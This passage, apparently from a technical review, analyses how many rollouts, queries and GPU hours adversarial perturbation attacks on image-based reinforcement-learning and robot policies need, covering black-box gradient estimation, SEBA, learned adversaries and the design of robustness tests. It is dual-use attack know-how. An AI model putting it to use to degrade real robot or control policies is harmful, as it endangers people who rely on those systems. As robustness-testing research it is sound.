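Suppose the attacker can add δ to the camera image but sees nothing of the victim's outputs, only the return of each episode. Every measurement now costs a rollout. Finite differences on a 64 × 64 colour image would take 2 × 12,288 = 24,576 rollouts, so the attacker might try a smaller number of random directions instead. Even if the returns had no noise, the accuracy would have a low ceiling:

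1. The attacker picks M random directions u₁, …, u_M, perpendicular to one another and of length 1. For each, the attacker runs the victim with δ + h·uᵢ and again with δ − h·uᵢ. For small h, the difference in return divided by 2h is g·uᵢ, the component of the true gradient g along uᵢ.
2. The rest of g stays unknown. The best estimate is the part the attacker has measured, ĝ = Σ (g·uᵢ)uᵢ.
3. Since ĝ·g = Σ (g·uᵢ)² = ‖ĝ‖², the cosine between ĝ and g is ‖ĝ‖/‖g‖.
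4. A full set of d perpendicular directions would capture all of ‖g‖². Random directions are equally good on average, so M of them capture a share of M/d. The average of a square root can't exceed the square root of the average, so

   direction accuracy ≤ √(M/d), on average

With 100 directions, or 200 rollouts, the accuracy is about 0.09. This is ten times the typical cosine of a random direction, but below the 0.45 that five trajectories give in the white-box example with R = 20. Reaching 0.45 here would take about 2,500 directions, and 0.9 would take almost 10,000. A white-box attacker avoids this limit because backpropagation gives the slope at every pixel for each recorded action.

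An attack can work despite a low accuracy. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on single images with a median of 50 queries. Each image has 3,072 values, so 50 random directions would give an accuracy of at most 0.13. If the budget is ten times the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, an accuracy of 0.1 can be enough. But the attacker could also stop at the first wrong answer, whereas a universal perturbation must keep working in episodes the attacker hasn't seen.

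#### A known subspace and noisy returns

The accuracy ceiling is much higher if the attacker knows a small subspace that contains much of the gradient. Suppose 32 directions hold half of the gradient's squared length. Measuring all 32 takes 64 rollouts and gives an accuracy of √0.5 = 0.71. Reaching that accuracy without knowing the subspace would take over 6,000 directions among all the pixels.

Wang and colleagues found 32 directions that held over 95% of the energy of their perturbations, but computed those directions from the victim's critic. An attacker without that access would have to get directions from a substitute policy or guess them, as Willmott and colleagues did with tiles. Guessing at random doesn't work, since 32 random directions hold about 0.3% of the gradient's squared length.

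Noise makes the subspace even more valuable. If the return of one episode has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two returns has a variance of 2σ², so each measured slope has a variance of σ²/(2h²). The M slopes together contribute noise with a squared length of Mσ²/(2h²), while the signal has a squared length of only M‖g‖²/d. The accuracy therefore falls to

√(M/d) / √(1 + dσ²/(2h²‖g‖²))

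The quantity h‖g‖ is the largest change in return that a perturbation of length h can cause. Suppose this is four standard deviations. That is generous for Ying and colleagues' depth-camera robot, whose success rate of 93% could fall by at most 3.6 standard deviations of a single outcome. The attacker then gets these accuracies, with the same subspace as before:

| Rollouts | All pixels, no noise | All pixels, noise | 32 directions, no noise | 32 directions, noise |
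|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 24,576 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the subspace, the attacker uses any rollouts beyond 64 to repeat measurements. When searching all the pixels, 200 noisy rollouts are practically worthless because they give an average accuracy of 0.005, less than the 0.009 that a random direction typically reaches. The number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d without noise and to d² when noise dominates. Reaching an accuracy of 0.5 across all the pixels would take about 3 million rollouts.

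These are calculations rather than experimental results, and they assume that the return changes linearly with δ. The problem is harder at the start if the victim is well trained, because a step in either direction along u may lower its return by about the same amount, in which case the difference between the two returns doesn't show which direction is better for the attack.

A tester with a simulator can remove some of the noise by running both rollouts in a pair from the same start with the same random numbers. Willmott and colleagues' results suggest that pairing helps. On images of handwritten digits, their two-query attack fooled the classifier 89% of the time after 1,000 queries. A second attack, which queried each image only once, reached 50% after the same number. It ranked groups of candidate perturbations by their loss and moved towards the better ones. Ranking limits the influence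 of extreme values, but it can't cancel the differences between images as pairing does. The search methods also differed, so pairing may not explain the whole gap.

### SEBA: learning the attack from steps instead of episodes

An attacker who sees the reward at every step, and not only the total, has much more to work with. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, used this to attack policies that act on camera images. Their attacker can run the victim and see its images, actions and rewards, but has no gradients. SEBA computes a new perturbation for every image, so it isn't a universal attack. It trains four networks:

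- A *shadow critic* predicts the return that follows from a perturbed image and the victim's action. It belongs to the attacker, who can therefore differentiate it.
- A *generator* turns each image into a perturbation that lowers the shadow critic's prediction.
- A *discriminator* tries to tell perturbed images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards less visible changes.
- A *world model* learns to predict the next image and reward, and supplies four simulated steps for every real one.

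Training alternates between two stages. In one, the attacker runs the victim under attack and updates the critic, keeping the generator fixed. In the other, the attacker updates the generator and discriminator, keeping the critic fixed.

The main test used five simulated control tasks and an l∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. These are average rewards over ten seeds, with the cost of each attack below:

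| | No attack | Change in action (white-box) | SimBA | PA-AD (white-box) | Learned optimal adversary | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 52 | 147 | 272 | 2 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 69 | 324 | 631 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 33 | 186 | 326 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 3 | 45 | 593 | 0 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 332 | 1 |
| Environment steps in training | – | none | none | 4 million | 4 million | 160,000 |
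| Victim queries in training | – | none | none | 4 million | 4 million | 800,000 |
| Victim queries per attacked step | – | 11 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SimBA is a random search that adds or subtracts one pattern at a time. It comes close to SEBA without any training, but it makes 400,000 queries per episode if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. At that rate, SEBA would save as many queries over two episodes as its training uses. That training takes 160,000 environment steps, which would be 160 episodes of the same length.

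Huang and colleagues also tested SEBA without its world model. It was about as strong but needed 800,000 environment steps. When they trained the critic on clean images, the attack was weaker on every task. On Walker Walk, for example, the policy's reward under attack was 118 instead of 36. This is direct evidence that data collected under attack is more useful than clean recordings, though it comes from a state-dependent attack.

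The comparison with the white-box attacks is less convincing. On three of the five tasks, SimBA did more damage than the white-box attack that maximises the change in action, so some baselines used their gradients poorly. In Atari Pong, SEBA reduced the score of a victim trained with the Rainbow algorithm to 3, after 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 queries. Tekgul and Marchal's fixed white-box perturbations drove other Pong agents to about −21 at a third of the budget, using one recorded episode. The victims differ, but the gap shows how much access to the parameters can help an attacker.

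PA-AD beat SEBA on all three Atari games, using 2 million steps. In Pong, it lowered the score to −21. The learned optimal adversary also used 2 million steps in Pong but only lowered the score from 21 to 18.

### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the adversary as a policy whose reward is the negative of the victim's. This works for robots that observe a dozen numbers. For an image of 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, the adversary has to choose about 21,000 numbers at every step, and random exploration in so many dimensions rarely finds anything useful. Huang and colleagues blame this for the adversary's weak results.

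PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, avoids most of that search. Its adversary learns only how the victim's action should change, and a separate step uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that causes the change. The 4 million and 2 million steps for both methods come from Huang and colleagues' own versions, which use SEBA's generator on the control tasks, so these figures don't show the minimum number of steps either method needs.

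In an older line of work, the attacker does not change the image. According to Xiao and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues attack the victim indirectly by training a second agent that acts in the same environment. The number of steps needed to train that agent would measure how hard it is to learn disruptive behavior, not how hard it is to find a perturbation.

Nakanishi and colleagues report how many steps are needed for adversaries that train alongside their victims. Adding one to an efficient training algorithm raised the total by 5 million environment steps on three simulated robots and by 10 million on a fourth. Each observation contains only 11 to 111 numbers, yet the adversaries used far more steps than SEBA. One reason may be that the victim kept changing, so the adversary had to keep relearning. Their own 2025 method derives the perturbations from the victim's value estimates and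 needs no extra steps, but only someone who is training the victim can use it that way.

Their tests also show that the extra steps aren't always worthwhile. On HalfCheetah, a standard policy scored 10,985 without an attack, 3,288 under an attack that maximises the change in action, and −51 under the strongest learned adversary. On Hopper, the strongest learned adversary lowered the score only from 3,199 to 2,979.

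Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report training an adversary on simulated four-legged robots in 2,000 steps. It isn't clear what they count as a step, so the figure can't be compared with the others. Their adversary also has an easier task, because the victim's gradients give the direction of the perturbation and the adversary learns only which of 34 inputs to disturb most.

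#### Why a state-dependent attack costs more

A universal perturbation is a single vector, so the attacker can use every frame of every rollout to estimate it. A state-dependent attack is a function from images to vectors, and if a robot's situations fell into 20 kinds that had nothing in common, estimating a separate perturbation for each kind would take roughly 20 times as much data as estimating one. Real situations overlap, and a network can apply what it learns in one to others, which reduces the data needed. But the network also has to learn to recognise the situations, and each change in the attack leads the victim into new ones.

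This comparison holds only for attackers with the same information. SEBA learned a whole function from 160,000 steps, while the calculation above gives millions of rollouts to find a single vector when the attacker sees only noisy returns. An attacker could presumably keep SEBA's shadow critic and replace the generator with one fixed δ. This should need even fewer steps, but nobody seems to have tried it.

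The table orders the attacks from the most knowledge to the least:

| What the attacker has | Kind of attack | Samples | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and clean recordings | Fixed, TORCS (Xiao and colleagues) | 10 | Frames |
| Parameters and fresh runs under attack | Fixed, Habitat (Ying and colleagues) | 5 to 15 | Trajectories |
| Action values for chosen images | Fixed, TORCS (Xiao and colleagues) | 71,000 to 847,000 | Queries, on 12 to 60 recorded frames |
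| Actions and the reward at each step | State-dependent, SEBA (Huang and colleagues) | 80,000 to 160,000 | Environment steps, plus 400,000 to 800,000 queries |
| Actions and the reward at each step | State-dependent, learned optimal adversary (Huang and colleagues' version) | 2 to 4 million | Environment steps, plus as many queries |
| Episode returns and a good 32-direction subspace | Fixed, calculated without noise | 64 | Rollouts |
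| Episode returns only | Fixed, calculated without noise | 24,576 | Rollouts, for a full gradient of a 64 × 64 colour image |
| Episode returns only | Fixed, calculated with noise | About 3 million | Rollouts, for a direction accuracy of 0.5 |

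## What more trajectories cost and when to stop

An attacker with the victim's parameters spends time running the victim in its environment, backpropagating through the policy at every recorded step, and testing the finished perturbation on new episodes. In Ying and colleagues' navigation experiment, testing probably took the longest. Their episodes last at most 500 actions, so 15 trajectories take at most 7,500 actions, while a test on 100 episodes takes up to 50,000. The 15 trajectories also require backpropagation, but backpropagating through each step would have to take almost six times as long as simulating the step and running the policy before they took as long as the test. It should take much less, because the attacker needs only the gradient for the image, not the gradients for the network's weights.

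Ying and colleagues used the small test set for this experiment to reduce computation, and most of the savings came from testing. Computing the nine perturbations takes 90 trajectories. Testing them takes 900 episodes on the small set and would have taken almost 9,000 on the Gibson set.

Shortening the test further is risky. Reward UAP left the robot with a success rate of 49% when computed from 5 trajectories and 43% when computed from 10. Separating those rates by two standard errors would take about 550 test episodes for each. *PerturBot* (2026), which proposes a training method for vision-language-action models, gives margins of about ±14 percentage points for its overall success rates and ±30 for each group of tasks, consistent with 95% intervals from 50 and 10 trials respectively. With 10 trials, it is hard to tell a policy that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of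 the time.

Rollouts also account for most of the compute used to train language models that carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. Wei and colleagues estimate that generating them took about 80% of the GPU time in their critic-free runs, not counting the processors that ran the terminals. With 128 trajectories per update, training with a critic matched critic-free training with 512, and took 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 trajectories per update, the critic no longer helped, and critic-free training reached the same score with 18% to 29% less compute. These comparisons rest on one training run per setting, but they suggest that an attacker should consider a critic mainly when rollouts are scarce.

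### Timings for Atari games and walking robots

Tekgul and colleagues timed their attacks on a 2021 set-up with two 12-core processors and an Nvidia Quadro P5000 graphics card. The table gives the seconds needed to compute one fixed perturbation:

| Victim | Averaged gradient | Iterative method, separate patterns | Iterative method, one pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 5.3 | 36.4 | 138.3 |
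| Pong, PPO | 7.0 | 41.9 | 138.3 |
| Pong, A2C | 7.2 | 11.4 | 55.5 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.02 | – | 8.8 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.02 | – | 35.9 |

The two entries of 138.3 also have the same standard deviation, so one is probably a copying error. The walking robots act on a single observation, so the two iterative versions are the same for them.

The iterative method's running time is hard to predict because the number of passes it needs varies. For the DQN agent, it averages 36.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 21.1. The extra time helped little in Pong at a budget of 0.01, where the averaged gradient already reduced the DQN agent to the worst possible score.

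Adding any of these perturbations to an image in Pong takes about 0.027 milliseconds per step, well within the roughly 16 milliseconds between frames. The original averaged-gradient attack instead computes its perturbation during play, which takes 5 to 7 seconds. During that time, the attacker must either freeze the game or let the victim make about 100 decisions undisturbed.

### Attacking once and attacking throughout training

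The difference between 5 seconds and 138 seconds hardly matters to someone attacking one frozen policy, because they spend the time only once and can use the result in every later episode.

It matters much more in *adversarial training*, which Schott and colleagues describe as training an agent against attacks to make it more robust. Each update changes the policy, so an old perturbation may no longer be the most damaging one. Training against a single fixed perturbation isn't enough because, as Tekgul and colleagues point out, an attacker can easily compute a new one for the retrained agent. Recomputing the perturbation after each of 1,000 updates would take 1.5, 10 or 38 hours at the three timings for the DQN agent. Collecting 15 navigation trajectories each time would take 7.5 million actions in total.

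The trainer could probably save some of this by starting each search from the previous perturbation. Taking fewer gradient steps per attack would also help, but it would weaken the training. *RobustVLA* (2025) recommends more steps for stronger adversarial training of robot policies and notes that they use more GPU memory and time.

Reusing a defence also saves rollouts, because the attack doesn't have to be repeated for every task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, took the parameter changes that adversarial training produced on some tasks and applied them to policies for other tasks, without further adversarial training. In trials on a physical robot arm with printed adversarial patches, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8%, which is still far from full protection.

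### Hours to days for large robot policies

Recent robot policies have billions of parameters, and attacking them takes much longer than attacking an Atari agent. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method, UADA, needed about 15 hours on one H100 GPU to produce a single patch for one suite of LIBERO tasks. The patch covers part of every image the robot sees. The paper's own attack recomputes its perturbation for every frame, and each gradient step takes 0.06 seconds.

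The claim that the per-frame attack is several orders of magnitude faster compares one step on one frame with the whole computation of a reusable patch. At the six steps per frame used in the paper's main test, the attack takes 0.36 seconds per frame and reaches 15 hours after 150,000 frames. That is 500 episodes of 300 frames, the size of the paper's test for each suite. The per-frame attack takes far less time for a check of a few episodes, but a tester who plans thousands of episodes may do better with the patch.

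Attacks without gradients can take days. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised the texture of a small ball to disturb two robot policies, Pi0 and RDT, when the ball is in view. Each iteration runs the robot once without the ball and twice with it, changing the texture in a random direction for one run and in the opposite direction for the other. They ran 500 iterations for each pair of model and task, and report that this took about a week on one A100 GPU.

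It is unclear from the wording whether the week covers one pair or all 26. If each evaluation is one rollout, all 26 pairs take up to 39,000 rollouts, which would average about 16 seconds each over a week. One pair takes up to 1,500, which would average almost seven minutes each, so the week seems more likely to cover all 26.

Testing here takes ten episodes for each pair, or 260 per difficulty level, which is less than 1% of the rollouts used for the search. The texture has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values, so by the earlier calculation, 500 random directions give an accuracy of at most about 0.10, even without noise. The attack still lowered average success by 31% to 40%, but someone who needs this many rollouts should look for a smaller search space before running more.

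### Many small updates or a few large ones

An attacker with a fixed number of trajectories also has to choose how many to use for each update of δ. McCandlish and colleagues derived a rule for the same choice in training. Suppose an attacker with exact gradients would need S updates to reach some given strength. With l trajectories per update and a constant noise ratio R, the attacker needs about

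- S(1 + R/l) updates,
- S(l + R) trajectories in total.

For S = 10 and R = 20, this gives:

| Trajectories per update | Updates | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 210 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 |

The attacker needs the fewest trajectories in total when each update uses only a few. Using more per update can still save time, because the attacker can run the trajectories for one update in parallel but has to make the updates one after another. At l = R, the attacker uses twice the minimum number of trajectories and twice the minimum number of updates. Going from 20 to 100 trajectories per update triples the total number of trajectories and saves only eight updates.

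The rule assumes the best step size for each l. McCandlish and colleagues found that R predicts the turning point only to within an order of magnitude. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the measured noise scale and the best batch size for training critics, so an attacker who trains a critic should choose the critic's batch size separately.

With only 15 trajectories, splitting them across several small updates loses no accuracy compared with a single update on all 15, provided the gradient hardly changes between updates and all the steps are the same size. The later trajectories also show how the victim behaves under attack, so the single update's only advantage is speed.

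Small updates waste data if the attacker rescales δ to the full budget after each one and takes steps as long as the budget. Each new estimate then largely overwrites the earlier ones, so the final direction depends mostly on the last few runs. Ying and colleagues avoid this by rescaling only at the end.

Baselines are another reason not to use too few runs per update. Wei and colleagues show that subtracting the average return of the runs in the same update multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/l, where l is the number of runs. With two runs, the expected gradient is half as long but still points in the right direction. With one run, the return minus its own average is zero, so the attacker learns nothing. Using the average return from earlier updates as the baseline would avoid this problem.

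Using many trajectories per update wastes data when l is far above R, since the direction is already accurate. It also wastes data at δ = 0 if the clean gradient misses mistakes that only matter in combination, because no number of clean runs can correct that.

### Splitting the sample in half

The attacker usually doesn't know R, but can estimate it from trajectories already collected:

1. Take N trajectories, all run with the same δ, and divide them at random into two halves.
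2. Estimate the gradient from each half and compute the cosine between the two estimates, k.
3. Each half has N/2 trajectories, and both estimates are noisy, so k ≈ 1/(1 + 2R/N).
4. Solving for the noise ratio gives R ≈ (N/2)(1/k − 1).
5. Putting this into the direction accuracy formula for all N trajectories gives an accuracy of about √(2k/(1 + k)).

With 20 trajectories and a cosine of 0.33, R is about 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, and the full estimate has an accuracy of 0.71. Other results from 20 trajectories would mean:

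| Cosine between halves | Noise ratio R | Accuracy of the full estimate | Trajectories for an accuracy of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 0.31 | 810 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.43 | 380 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 0.71 | 85 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 0.87 | 28 |
| 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 11 |

The attacker can then predict how much another batch would improve the accuracy. If R equals N, doubling the sample raises the accuracy from 0.71 to 0.82, a gain of 15%. If N is already four times R, the gain from doubling it is only 5%, and the attacker might do better to use those runs for another update or a longer test.

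A low cosine makes the estimate of R unstable, as the first two rows show. Noisy estimates can also agree closely by chance if the noise lies in only a few directions. The cosine between two estimates that are pure noise is typically about 0.03 in absolute value if the noise is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, but about 0.3 if it is spread over ten. The attacker should therefore average k over several splits, and preferably over fresh samples, before solving for R. A negative average means the sample contains no measurable signal.

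Ilyas and colleagues compared repeated estimates of training gradients in a similar way, while McCandlish and colleagues use lengths instead of angles. Noise makes an estimate longer, so the attacker can compare A, the average squared length of the one-trajectory estimates, with B, the squared length of their mean:

- variance of one estimate: V ≈ (A − B)/(1 − 1/N)
- squared length of the true gradient: ‖g‖² ≈ (N·B − A)/(N − 1)

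If 20 trajectories give A = 21 and B = 2, then V = 20 and ‖g‖² = 1, so R is again 20. This version needs no random split. The ratio of two noisy estimates is biased, though, so McCandlish and colleagues average V and ‖g‖² separately over many updates before dividing.

### When the halves agree on the wrong direction

The cosine between halves measures noise and can't detect bias. Suppose the plain objective points 60 degrees away from the true gradient and the two halves have a cosine of 0.95. The estimated accuracy would then be 0.99, but the actual accuracy would be about 0.49.

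An attacker who can also compute an unbiased estimate, for example from the return-to-go, can check for this. The expected cosine between a biased estimate and an independent unbiased one is approximately

c × (split-half accuracy of the biased estimate) × (split-half accuracy of the unbiased estimate)

where c is the accuracy the biased signal would have with unlimited data. If the two accuracies are 0.98 and 0.71 and the cosine between the estimates is 0.35, c is about 0.5. The attacker then knows that more trajectories will not rescue the biased signal. The two estimates have to come from different trajectories, or shared noise will make them look too similar.

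Dependence between the halves also inflates the cosine. If the attacker splits frames instead of whole trajectories, nearly identical neighbouring frames end up in both halves. If all the runs come from three buildings, both halves contain the same buildings, so they can produce similar directions that fail in a fourth. Putting different buildings in each half reduces this inflation. Rare events, unlike visible noise, can leave the cosine high when the gradient estimate is wrong. If one run in a hundred contributes most of the gradient, two halves of ten runs will probably both miss it, and their cosine may still be high.

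Once δ has reached an l2 budget, part of the gradient may point towards a longer δ, which the budget forbids. The gradient estimates from the two halves can match on this part, so the attacker should remove the component along δ from both estimates before comparing them.

Even an accurate gradient doesn't guarantee a strong attack. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) found that the better-performing set-ups for a simulated reaching task had less accurate gradients, and suggests that noise can help a learner escape shallow local optima. An attacker can use the split-half test to check whether more data would improve the direction of the next step, but must run new episodes with the finished δ to measure how much damage it does.

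### Reporting a robustness test

A tester should therefore compute perturbations from several sample sizes, for example 5, 15 and 45 trajectories, and repeat each size with fresh draws. Each perturbation needs its own test, which sounds expensive, but the tester can give each one fewer episodes. Suppose the victim's true success rate under attack varies between draws with a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%. With 15 trajectories per draw and 500 independent test episodes in total, the average success rate has these errors:

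| Draws | Test episodes per draw | Total episodes, including estimation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 515 | 10.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 575 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 25 | 800 | 3.2 points |

Using five draws halves the error but takes 12% more episodes. If every episode takes the same amount of compute and backpropagation takes little, the most efficient test uses about 19 episodes per draw. This is √(15 × 0.25/0.01), where 0.25 is the variance of a single success or failure and 0.01 is the variance between draws.

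The average describes a typical attack, but a tester also wants to know how bad the worst one is. The lowest of five measured success rates exaggerates the damage. If all five perturbations left the policy with a 50% success rate and each were tested on 100 episodes, the lowest measured rate would average about 44%. To avoid this bias, the tester should pick the strongest perturbation on one set of episodes and report its result on another.

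If the policy's success is still falling at the largest sample size, the tester has not yet found how weak the policy is. If it has levelled off, the next step is to change the attack's objective, because a biased attack levels off too. In Wang and colleagues' results, an established attack that shifts the victim's actions as far as possible reduced DreamerV3's score in Pong by 67% but its reward on the walking task by only 2%. Their own attack reduced the walking reward by 26%. A tester who had tried only the established attack on the walking agent could have called the agent robust, however many episodes the test included.
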